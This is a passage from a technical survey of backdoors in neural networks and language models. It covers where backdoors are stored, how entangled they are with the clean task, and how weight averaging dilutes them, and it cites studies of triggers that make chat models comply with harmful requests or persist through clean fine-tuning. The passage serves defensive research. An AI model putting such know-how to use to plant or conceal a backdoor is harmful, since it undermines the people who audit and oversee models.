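The comparison with backdoors has limits. In these networks, the gradients from mislabelled images pointed largely against those from correct images, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the period in which the network memorized them. A typical trigger is nearly orthogonal to the clean task, so the clean training data opposes it much less. A backdoor also has to work on inputs the network has never seen.

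### Tracing backdoors in language models

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP module, which processes each position separately. The layers add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers have tried to find out which of these parts a backdoor uses, usually by disabling or replacing the output of a part and checking what the model writes.

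In 2023, *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* identified the MLP modules in early layers, together with the first step that turns words into vectors, as most important to the backdoor. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied attention heads instead. They put three kinds of backdoor into two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5: a wrong topic label for news articles, a fixed refusal to every request, and compliance with harmful requests.

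Yu and colleagues recorded each attention head's average output on triggered inputs. Then they ran the model on clean inputs, replaced one head's output at a time with that head's recorded average, and measured how much more probable the backdoor's response became. They ranked all the heads by this increase and found that most had almost no effect.

Their abstract states that disabling about 3% of the heads is enough to cut the attack success rate by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six combinations of model and backdoor. With 32 heads disabled, attack success on the news labels in Llama-2 fell from 100% to 10%, but the fixed-refusal attack still succeeded 70% of the time in the same model and 91% of the time in Qwen2.5. Disabling the top-ranked head alone changed little in most cases.

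Even the 70% attack success rate is too low. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the fixed-refusal test but had another language model judge the answers. Yu and colleagues had counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the exact refusal sentence. After 32 heads were removed, Llama-2 often refused in slightly different words, and counting those refusals raised the attack success rate to about 99%. Both models also began to refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger. The replication covers only one of the three backdoors, so the low figures for the other two may still be right.

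Other studies report both more and less localization. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that replacing the learned attention pattern of single attention heads in critical layers with a uniform one lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that reason in vectors instead of words, where no single head had a causal effect above 0.03, compared with 0.90 for a backdoor in an ordinary language model. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that triggers make the heads of a backdoored model unusually similar, which suggests that many heads respond to the trigger.

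Some of this disagreement may come from treating detection and control as the same thing. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. A sequence of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. Kulumba and colleagues had earlier traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. Early attention heads combine the three words into a signal at the last position of the trigger, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, and the last MLP module turns it into French words.

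Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They looked for features that were active on triggered text but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They then removed those features from the model's activations on triggered prompts, and added them to its activations on prompts without a trigger.

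Many features in the attention and MLP modules detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French, and adding them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream had a much larger effect. In one set of runs, removing a group of them lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in French by 79 percentage points, and adding a single one made 89% of prompts without a trigger continue in French. For German, good detectors were easy to find but steering mostly failed, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

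When a unit is active every time the trigger appears, that activity may be a by-product of the backdoor, so activity alone is a poor guide to where the backdoor is stored. A map of active units will tend to overstate how widely the backdoor is spread.

### Whether different models use the same place

Some indirect evidence supports Li and colleagues' other claim, that different backdoored models rarely use the same location. Maini and colleagues found that the critical layers changed with the network and the data. They could also choose the location by reserving a few units for each image during training. Removing those units afterward cut agreement with the wrong labels from 99% to 3%. In text classification, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained transformers to memorize wrong labels for 12 tasks, and the layers involved depended on the task.

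But models built from the same base model start with the same components, and a backdoor can reuse them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the heads that process the triggers in Gaperon with the heads that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two sets of 20 heads, that would mean about 6 to 12 in common. If the base model already has heads for choosing a language, backdoors that separate attackers plant to switch the output language will probably use some of the same heads.

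*Backdoor Collapse* also concludes that different backdoors use shared pathways, although it studied backdoors within one model. The French and German triggers shared some features in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model but not in the 1-billion-parameter version. The backdoor vectors of Pawlak and colleagues, which come from a common base model, also have cosine similarities well above zero.

"Rarely" therefore seems too strong for models that share a base model and have similar backdoors. It is more plausible when the target behaviours or the tasks differ. Gaperon is also a special case, because its developers planted the triggers during pretraining and the triggers produce a behaviour the model already had.

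### How a dense change can act through a few units

A dense change in the weights can have a very simple effect. Suppose that fine-tuning changes one weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = u\,v^\top,$$

where $v$ is the direction in which the trigger shifts the layer's input and $u$ is the direction in which the layer's output should move. For an input $x$, the change adds $u\,(v^\top x)$ to the output. If $v^\top x$ is zero on clean inputs, nothing happens to them. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, $\Delta W$ has a million entries, and in general none of them is zero. If the entries of $u$ and $v$ look like random draws from a normal distribution, the Hoyer sparsity of $\Delta W$ is about $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$, which is close to the values that Pawlak and colleagues measured. Yet the whole change depends on a single direction of the input, and blocking that direction switches it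 off.

Changes of this kind can produce real backdoors. Yu and colleagues planted theirs with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method in which the change to each adjusted matrix is a sum of a few such products, in this case 16. So a backdoor can be spread over many weights even though it changes each matrix along only a few directions.

Redundancy can also reconcile the two claims, because the weights that are enough to cause a behaviour may not be the only ones that store it. In the invented two-input network described earlier, restoring one of the two changed weights left the backdoor working on a review that scored −1 but not on one that scored −2. The backdoor needed only one of the changed weights for the first review but both for the second.

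Telling whether a backdoor sits in a few weights or in many requires two interventions on the same weights. The experimenter needs a ranking of the weights and two models, one backdoored and one clean, fine-tuned from the same base model on the same task. A removal test resets the $k$ highest-ranked weights of the backdoored model to their values in the clean model. A transplant test copies those $k$ weights from the backdoored model into the clean one. The experimenter repeats both tests for increasing $k$, using $k$ random weights as a control, and checks clean accuracy each time.

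If a small $k$ is enough both to destroy the backdoor and to create it in the clean model, those $k$ weights store it. If the transplant creates a backdoor but the removal doesn't destroy the original, other weights store it too. If the removal destroys the backdoor but the transplant doesn't create one, the backdoor needs those weights but also depends on changes elsewhere. A backdoor is spread in the strict sense if both tests need a large $k$ under every ranking anyone tries.

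Yu and colleagues come close to this design, though they worked with activations instead of weights. Besides disabling the 32 top-ranked heads, they added up the average outputs of those heads on triggered inputs and inserted the sum into one layer while the model read a clean input. (They call this sum a backdoor vector, but it isn't a difference between weights.) The attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages, were:

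| Model and backdoor | Triggered inputs, model intact | Triggered inputs, 32 heads disabled | Clean inputs, sum of 32 heads added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 10% | 48% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 66% |
| Llama-2, harmful requests | 76% | 4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 92% | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 79% | 54% | 27% |

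Sums built from 32 random heads produced the backdoor's output on at most 7% of clean inputs. In Llama-2, the backdoor for harmful requests looks localized, since its top 32 heads are nearly enough to cause it and it hardly works without them. The fixed-refusal backdoor in the same model looks redundant, because its top heads can trigger the refusal on most clean inputs, but disabling them leaves most of the backdoor in place, or nearly all of it according to the replication. In Qwen2.5, the backdoor for harmful requests depends only partly on its top heads, and they rarely cause it on their own.

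These labels are tentative because the last column gives the best result over all layers, and because adding the outputs of many layers to a single one puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. Still, the same method found very different arrangements in the same model, so a general rule about where backdoors sit is unlikely.

A removal test alone can fail to show whether a backdoor sits in a few weights or in many. Khilar restored some weights without disabling the backdoor. Those weights may have held one of several copies of it, or they may have contained traces of the trigger without helping to cause the output. Transplanting them into a clean model would distinguish these two possibilities.

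## Measuring how entangled a backdoor is with the clean task

Removal and transplant tests locate a backdoor, but a defender also needs to know how much clean accuracy the model would lose if the backdoor were removed. A pruning curve shows this only for one ranking of units. Of the more general measures of entanglement, some compare a model's outputs, others compare its gradients or activations, and one uses mainly the data. They can give different results for the same backdoor, so it matters what each one is computed from.

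### Weight disentanglement error

One approach is to add two task vectors to the base model, first separately and then together, and count how many predictions change. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, developed this measure to explain why adding and subtracting task vectors works at all. They call a model weight disentangled if each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks with vectors $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, scaling coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and sets of inputs $D_1$ and $D_2$ that do not overlap, this means

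$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_1\tau_1) & x \in D_1 \\ f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_2\tau_2) & x \in D_2 \\ f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The weight disentanglement error measures how far a model is from the first two lines:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_k\tau_k),\; f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big].$$

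For a classifier, the distance is 1 if the two predicted labels differ and 0 if they are the same, so each term is a share of inputs.

With a backdoor, the first task is the clean task and the second is the response to the trigger. Suppose that adding the trigger's vector to a model with the clean vector changes the predicted label on 4% of clean inputs, and that adding the clean vector to a model with only the trigger's vector changes it on 10% of triggered inputs. The error is then 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. It can range from 0, where the two vectors do not interfere, to 2, where combining them changes every prediction.

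A total of 0.14 could also come from 14% of clean inputs and no triggered ones, which would be worse for a defender. Reporting the two terms separately is therefore better.

The error also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that a CLIP network's linear approximation around the base weights was more disentangled than the network itself. When they added the task vectors of eight image tasks at once, the linear version kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the original network. But its average accuracy was lower, at 57.1% compared with 71.4%.

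The same comparison shows why the measure is useful for backdoors. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted a task vector to make the model forget a task, accuracy on that task fell to 14.8% in the linear version, which was more disentangled, and to 24.0% in the original. Accuracy on a control task was almost the same, at 60.3% for the linear version and 60.7% for the original.

For the original network, the error was low in a small region around the base model and rose when the coefficients exceeded 1. The error is 0 for any pair of vectors when both coefficients are 0, because every model in the formula is then the base model. The useful measurement is therefore how far the region of low error extends. Networks with random starting weights did not show disentanglement between tasks, which suggests that pretraining produces it.

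### A test on backdoored CLIP models

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, applied the measure to backdoors. They poisoned 3% of the images used to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder, with one of three triggers: a patch of random noise, faint noise over the whole image, or a slight warping of the image. To estimate a trigger vector, they fine-tuned each backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images and took the resulting change in the weights, $\hat\tau_t$. (This differs from the backdoor vector $b$, which requires a clean fine-tuned model for comparison.)

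They scaled this vector by the coefficient $\alpha^*$ at which subtracting it from the backdoored model brought the attack success rate to zero. The clean vector was whatever then remained of the original fine-tuning:

$$\hat\tau_c = (\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) - \alpha^*\hat\tau_t.$$

Heat maps over many pairs of coefficients showed large regions of low error. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that the backdoor and the clean task correspond to distinct directions in weight space.

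The way they define the clean vector weakens this evidence. Take $\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$ as the trigger vector and set both coefficients to 1. The combined model is

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \hat\tau_c + \alpha^*\hat\tau_t = \theta_{\text{backdoored}},$$

which is the backdoored model itself. The model with only the clean vector is the backdoored model after the subtraction. At this point, then, the clean term is just the share of clean images on which the subtraction changes the prediction, so it restates the removal result. In the removal experiments, clean accuracy fell by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the data set and trigger. Two models whose accuracies differ by 4 points must disagree on at least 4% of the images, so with the same coefficients the clean term would be at least 0.01 to 0.04.

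The triggered term does add evidence. It compares the backdoored model with the base model plus the trigger vector, on triggered images. The backdoored models gave the attacker's label to between 91% and almost 100% of these images. A low value therefore means the trigger vector alone can create the backdoor in a model that never had it, so this term serves as a transplant test for a whole vector.

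Even so, both terms could be small merely because the trigger vector makes the attacker's label more likely on every input. It might do this because all 2,000 images used to estimate it carried that label. Adding such a vector to the base model would make the model give triggered images the attacker's label. Subtracting it from the backdoored model would suppress the label on every input, but among clean images this would harm accuracy only on those that really belong to that class, about 1% of the test set in CIFAR-100.

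Measuring the error with a clean coefficient of 0 and a trigger coefficient of 1 can rule this out. The clean term then compares the base model's predictions on clean images with and without the trigger vector. These predictions stay the same if the vector affects only images containing the trigger. A low error here would therefore be better evidence of disentanglement than a low error with both coefficients at 1.

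### Why two task vectors might not interfere

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, try to explain where disentanglement comes from. They start from the linear approximation

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau^\top J(x),$$

where $J(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output on input $x$. Under this approximation, adding a second vector $\tau_2$ to a model that already has $\tau_1$ changes the output by $\tau_2^\top J(x)$. The first task therefore stays unaffected exactly when

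$$\tau_2^\top J(x) = 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in D_1.$$

For a backdoor, this means that the trigger's vector must change the weights only in combinations that have no effect on clean outputs.

They prove that this condition holds if the model uses separate internal features for the two tasks, a property they call task-feature specialization. This property also implies that weight matrix columns belonging to different tasks are orthogonal. In a pretrained CLIP model, the angles between columns clustered sharply around 90°.

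Liu, Yin and colleagues treat this orthogonality as a clue to specialization, not as a cause of disentanglement. It seems like weak evidence, because random columns of several hundred numbers would also be nearly orthogonal.

The guarantee does not apply when tasks share features, as Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The language-switching backdoors in Gaperon are probably an example, because their triggers use some of the same attention heads that normally encode the output language.

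However, a backdoor and the clean task can share a feature without interfering. In the invented two-input network, hidden unit 1 carries both the signal and half of the trigger's effect, yet clean outputs stay the same. So specialization is sufficient but not necessary for disentanglement.

The linear approximation is a further weakness. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that fine-tuned CLIP models perform much better than their linear approximations, and that adding task vectors also relies on the nonlinear part, so a condition derived from the linear approximation can't fully explain how those models behave.

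### Fisher overlap

Another way to measure entanglement is to test whether two behaviours depend on the same weights. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) did this in *Fuse to Forget* for shortcuts in BERT classifiers of film reviews. They planted the shortcuts with special tokens absent from the original text. For instance, one shortcut set the label according to which of two tokens came first.

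Their measure starts with the Fisher information of each weight $\theta_i$, estimated from $N$ examples as

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

This number is large if a small change to the weight strongly affects the probability of the label. The full Fisher information is a matrix with one row and one column per weight, far too large to compute for BERT. Zaman and colleagues kept only its diagonal and scaled the entries to add up to 1.

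For two such matrices $F$ and $G$, the Fisher overlap is $1 - d^2$, with

$$d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}\!\left(F + G - 2(FG)^{1/2}\right).$$

Since both matrices are diagonal and their entries $f_i$ and $g_i$ add up to 1, this reduces to

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{f_i\,g_i}.$$

The overlap is 1 if importance is distributed across the weights in the same way for both behaviours, and 0 if no weight matters to both. For example, if there are three weights and the distributions are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, only the first weight matters to both behaviours, so the overlap is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$.

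Zaman and colleagues compared two pairs of models in which each model had learned a different shortcut. They took 200 validation reviews and left them unchanged for the ordinary task. For each shortcut, they copied the reviews, reversed the labels and inserted the tokens that pointed to the reversed label, so that only the shortcut could lead to that label.

| Pair of models | Overlap for the common task | Overlap for the differing shortcuts |
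|---|---|---|
| Token in context, ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Token in context, single token | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models handle common knowledge with similar weights and differing knowledge with "distinct sets of weights". The figures support a difference in that direction, but distinct sets would have an overlap of 0. If both shortcuts used the same number of weights, and each depended equally on all of its weights, an overlap of 0.69 would mean the two sets shared 69% of their weights.

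The study also does not report a chance baseline. If each weight's gradient were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, two unrelated behaviours would have an expected overlap of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ with one example each, and about 0.998 with 200 examples each. Real gradients vary much more from weight to weight, so neither number is the right baseline for BERT, but the gap between them shows how much the chance level can depend on the number of examples, which is unrelated to the shortcuts. Comparing two models that learned the same shortcut would have been a useful reference point.

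The lower overlap for shortcuts may also come partly from the inputs. Both models received the same 200 reviews for the common task, whereas each shortcut had its own altered copy of them. The shortcuts in the second pair are related, because the single-token rule also solves every example of the token-in-context rule, but their overlap was no higher than in the first pair.

These comparisons are between two models. An experimenter could measure how entangled a backdoor is with the clean task within one model by applying the same formula to clean inputs and to triggered inputs with the attacker's label. The result would need careful interpretation, because a backdoored model is often almost certain of the attacker's label on triggered inputs. This makes the gradients of the log-probability close to zero, and rescaling the matrix hides how small they were.

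Squaring the gradients also discards their signs. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of two behaviours are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. After squaring and scaling, both become $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the Fisher overlap is 1. But the gradients are perpendicular, so a small step along one has no effect on the other behaviour.

### Angles between gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measure the angle directly. With $g_b$ for the gradient on triggered inputs and $g_c$ for the gradient on clean ones, the angle is

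$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{g_b^\top g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}\right).$$

When the two gradients are at 90°, a small step along one leaves the other behaviour unchanged. If both gradients come from the training loss, a step of clean training strengthens the backdoor when the angle is below 90° and weakens it when the angle is above 90°.

Their theory explains why orthogonality should protect a backdoor from clean training. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights after the model has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c$ the weights after further training on the clean task. To first order, the output on a triggered input $x_b$ is then

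$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\theta_b)^\top(\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

Zhang and colleagues assume that the gradient is perpendicular to the whole change from $\theta_b$ to $\theta_c$, so the last term is zero and the backdoor's output stays the same. This is essentially the condition that Liu, Yin and colleagues derive, except that the second vector is now the clean task and the starting point is the backdoored model. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so its usefulness depends on how closely real networks satisfy it.

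Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a patch trigger. The network learned the backdoor within the first 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when clean accuracy was still 71%. The angle was 72° at that point and 79° at the end of training, when clean accuracy had reached 94%. In a second experiment, they trained on the poisoned data for 10 epochs and then only on clean data for 100 more. The angle was 71° after the first stage and 73° after the second, and the attack success rate was 100% both times.

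They count an angle of about 70° as orthogonal, which seems generous. The cosine of 72° is 0.31, while two random directions among the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 typically have a cosine of 0.0003. At 0.31, a small step along the clean gradient affects the backdoor nearly a third as much as an equal step along the backdoor's own gradient. The backdoor's survival in the second experiment therefore cannot be due to orthogonality alone.

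Some departure from 90° is to be expected, because a triggered input also contains ordinary content. The two-input network shows this. For the review with $s = -1$, the gradients of the output with and without the trigger are 84° apart. For the gradients of the training loss, the angle is 96°, since the attacker wants the output to go up on the triggered review while the clean label requires it to go down on the original. Restoring both layers would remove this backdoor with no loss of clean accuracy, yet neither angle is 90°. (The Fisher overlap for the same two inputs is 0.25.)

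This example also shows that the choice of gradient can determine whether an angle is above or below 90°. The project page for *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* describes the measure as the angle between the "benign and backdoor gradients", while the paper's assumption uses the gradient of the network's output. An angle of 72° between output gradients would not be enough to show whether clean training strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

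Clean fine-tuning should have little effect on an orthogonal backdoor, but a defender who can identify the backdoor's direction can remove it without much harm to the clean task. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 attacks and 12 defences, and found that the defences did worst against backdoors with low orthogonality or low linearity. They measure linearity by how well a linear regression predicts the changes in a layer's outputs from the changes in its inputs, and the patch trigger scored 0.99 out of 1. The finding makes sense for defences that depend on separating the backdoor from the clean task, as many of the 12 do in some form.

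Both gradient measures can also differ between networks that compute the same function. In a ReLU network without normalization layers, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. But it makes the gradients for the first layer's weights ten times smaller and those for the second layer's weights ten times larger. The second layer then dominates both the angle and the Fisher overlap, even though the backdoor behaves as before.

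### Projecting clean features onto the backdoor's direction

Entanglement can also be measured in the activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of one layer, and $q$ the direction in which the trigger shifts them on average, scaled to length 1. If $\bar h$ is the average activation on clean inputs, the share of clean variation along the backdoor's direction is

$$p = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(q^\top(h(x) - \bar h))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(x) - \bar h\|^2\big]}.$$

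When $p$ is 0, activations on clean inputs do not vary along $q$, so a defender could fix the activation in that direction at its clean average without affecting those inputs. $p$ is 1 if all clean variation lies along $q$. If the activations have 512 dimensions and vary equally in all of them, $p$ is $1/512$, or about 0.2%.

For linear models, Peinemann and colleagues found two conditions under which poisoning leaves all clean outputs unchanged, and $p = 0$ is one of them.

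In deep networks, a direction with a small $p$ can still be important, because even a little variation can decide between two similar classes. A direction with a lot of variation may also have no effect on the output. The formula covers only one direction in one layer, whereas a backdoor can use several. Experimenters should therefore also block the direction and measure clean accuracy.

The high-dimensional theory of Flynn and colleagues contains a related measure for linear models. They express the overlap between the signal $\mu$ and the trigger $v$ as

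$$g_{\mu v} = \mu^\top R\,v,$$

where $R$ is a positive definite matrix that depends on the data's covariance and the training settings. Their approximation for nearly orthogonal triggers requires this number to vanish as the dimension grows.

The matrix $R$ matters because a trigger can be perpendicular to the signal in the input and still overlap with it in training. Take $\mu = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, whose ordinary inner product is 0. If

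$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

then $g_{\mu v} = 0.3$. To compare different triggers, one can divide by $\sqrt{g_{\mu\mu}\,g_{vv}}$, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1.

In their exact formula for squared error, the trained model's alignment with the trigger is proportional to this overlap, $g_{\mu v}$, when the trigger's strength in training is zero. Part of this alignment belongs to the clean task, so a defender who removed all of it would lose some of the signal.

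### Distance between clean and backdoor data

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, compare the tasks themselves. They describe a task by the joint distribution of its inputs and labels, and call the clean distribution $D_P$ and the backdoor distribution $D_B$. The backdoor distribution contains triggered inputs with the attacker's label in addition to clean examples. The backdoor distance is

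$$d(D_P, D_B) = \sup_{h}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_P}[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_B}[h(x,y)]\Big),$$

where $h$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1. One can think of $h$ as a detector that receives an input with its label and guesses which distribution the pair came from. The distance is 0 if even the best detector can do no better than chance, and 1 if it can always tell.

The raw distance mostly reflects the fraction of examples that are poisoned. Suppose a trigger never occurs in clean data and appears in 1% of the backdoor distribution. A perfect detector can recognise that 1%, but the other 99% look the same under both distributions, so the distance is 0.01.

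To compare different attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work and by $\beta$, a parameter that sets the share of poison as $\beta/(1+\beta)$. The result is close to 1 for a backdoor that differs from the clean task as much as possible.

On CIFAR-10, with backdoors that turned one class into another and $\beta = 0.1$, an ordinary patch trigger scored 0.98. Tang and colleagues estimated that the patched images were about 400 times less probable under the clean distribution than the originals. Smaller, less visible triggers can reduce this ratio, but reducing it alone hardly affects the distance. If the clean model assigns all its probability to the true label and the backdoored model assigns all its probability to the attacker's label, the detector can distinguish the two distributions by the label, however common the trigger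 is. The distance falls substantially only if the triggered inputs are plausible as clean data and the two models give them similar label probabilities.

One attack in the comparison trained the model to produce similar internal features for triggered and clean images. It scored 0.67 and had an attack success rate of 83%, compared with almost 100% for the patch. Halving $\beta$ lowered its score to 0.49 and its success rate to 72%. But a smaller distance does not always make a backdoor less effective. A backdoor that Tang and colleagues optimized for a small distance scored 0.37 and succeeded on 99.85% of triggered inputs.

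The distance between a backdoor and the clean task is only indirectly related to their entanglement. It depends only on data and outputs, not on how a network stores the backdoor, although a backdoor that resembles the clean task may well use more of the same features. In experiments with four data sets and six detection methods, Tang and colleagues found that backdoors with a larger distance were easier to detect. They did not test whether the distance also predicts how much clean accuracy a defender loses by removing the backdoor.

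The distance is also hard to estimate in practice. The calculation requires the output probabilities of a backdoored and a clean model on triggered inputs, and the probability of those inputs under the clean distribution. Tang and colleagues estimated the latter with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images similar to its training data. The result therefore depends on how well that network represents rare images.

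### Separability of activations

A simpler test is to check whether triggered inputs and clean inputs of the target class form separate clusters in a network's activations. The clean inputs have to come from the target class. If a backdoor makes the network label a triggered cat as an airplane, the final activations will naturally differ from those for an ordinary cat, but they don't have to differ from those for an ordinary airplane.

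One way to express the separation is to choose a direction $w$ and divide the distance between the two group means, $m_{\text{trigger}}$ and $m_{\text{target}}$, by the standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group along $w$:

$$D = \frac{|w^\top(m_{\text{trigger}} - m_{\text{target}})|}{\sigma}.$$

If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means correctly classifies a fraction $\Phi(D/2)$ of the inputs. This is 50% at $D = 0$, 69% at $D = 1$ and 98% at $D = 4$.

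*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) summarizes earlier work that attributes such separation to shortcut learning. On that view, the network learns the trigger as an easy feature of its own, and triggered inputs form a distinct cluster. But the same summary cites two attacks by Qi and colleagues as counterexamples. The attack that Tang and colleagues scored at 0.67 also kept second-to-last-layer features similar and still succeeded on most triggered inputs.

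A backdoor that is hard to separate from the clean task in one layer may be easy to separate in another. An early layer may detect the trigger with a few dedicated units, and later layers may then move the input into the target class's normal cluster. A defender who looked only at the later layers would find no difference between triggered inputs and clean inputs of the target class, even though blocking the early units might remove the backdoor with little harm to the clean task.

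High separability also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor can be removed with little loss of clean accuracy. Two groups can lie far apart along a direction that the clean task also uses. For example, photographs with the trigger might all have unusually high values of a feature that the network needs to recognize airplanes. The clusters would be easy to tell apart, but removing the feature would harm clean accuracy. The projection $p$ would reflect this overlap if clean inputs varied a lot along that feature, but $D$ would not.

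### The access that each measure needs

All of these measures need the trigger or a good estimate of it, so they mostly suit researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. A defender can sometimes reconstruct an approximate trigger from the model, as Abdelraheem and colleagues did in some of their experiments, but errors in the reconstruction would carry over to the measure.

| Measure | Value that points to little entanglement | Access needed |
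|---|---|---|
| Weight disentanglement error | 0 | Weights of the base and backdoored models, a trigger vector, clean and triggered inputs (labels only to estimate the vector) |
| Fisher overlap | 0 | Weights and gradients, clean and triggered inputs with labels |
| Angle between gradients | 90° | Weights and gradients, clean and triggered inputs, labels if the gradients come from the loss |
| Clean variation along the backdoor's direction, $p$ | 0 | Activations on clean and triggered inputs |
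| Weighted inner product, $g_{\mu v}$ | 0 | Class centres, covariance of the data, training settings, the trigger's direction |
| Backdoor distance, scaled | Close to 1, but only indirect evidence | The trigger, the share of poison, output probabilities of a backdoored and a clean model, a generative model of the data |
| Separability of activations, $D$ | High, but only indirect evidence | Activations on triggered inputs and on clean inputs of the target class |

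## What weight averaging does to a correlation held by one model

Unlike these measures, averaging a downloaded model's weights with those of other models requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor training data. If only one of $n$ models has the backdoor, averaging shrinks its backdoor vector to $1/n$ of its original size, but the attack success rate can fall by a larger or smaller factor.

### Dilution in the two-input network

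The invented two-input network shows what this shrinking does to individual predictions. Its backdoored version outputs $s + t$, where $s$ is the signal and $t$ is 3 when the trigger is present. The clean version outputs $s$. Averaging one backdoored network with $n - 1$ clean ones reduces each of the two changed weights from 0.5 to $0.5/n$, so the output becomes

$$s + \frac{t}{n}.$$

All $n$ networks treat $s$ in the same way, so clean outputs stay as they were. A negative review with $s = -1$ and the trigger gets these outputs:

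| Models averaged | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | positive |
| 2 | +0.5 | positive |
| 3 | 0 | tie |
| 4 | −0.25 | negative |

The output falls smoothly as more models are averaged, but the label changes at a threshold. With four models, the trigger still raises the output by 0.75. This is too little to flip this review but would be enough to flip one with $s = -0.5$, so the backdoor still works on some inputs.

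The attack success rate depends on how many reviews lie on each side of the threshold. Suppose the signal in negative reviews is normally distributed around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The attack success rate is almost exactly 100% for the backdoored network alone, 98% for an average of two models, 50% for three, 16% for four and about 5% for five. Averaging two models therefore halves the trigger's effect on the output but barely reduces attack success, while averaging five cuts the effect to a fifth and attack success to about a twentieth.

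Dilution can also be faster than $1/n$. In the variant of the network where two changes lie on the same path, the output was $s + 1.25t$, and $0.25t$ of that came from the product of the two changes. Averaging divides each change by $n$, so their product is divided by $n^2$. With two models, the response to the trigger is $0.5625t$, or 45% of the original instead of 50%. A backdoor that depended mainly on changes in several layers acting together would fade much faster. But Li and colleagues found that such products are usually small in fine-tuned models, so $1/n$ is a reasonable first guess.

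The calculation assumes that all the models come from the same base model, so that weights in the same position have the same function. If the clean network's two hidden units are swapped, together with their weights, the network still outputs $s$. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions gives a network that outputs $0.5s + 0.5t$, which responds to the trigger even though neither version did.

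### Shortcuts, biases and memorized text

Zaman and colleagues tested dilution on the same BERT classifiers for which they measured Fisher overlap. They planted a different shortcut in each model, using about a sixth of the training reviews, and trained each model until it followed its shortcut on more than 95% of test examples. In these examples, the special tokens alone determined the label, so a model that ignored the tokens would be right about half the time.

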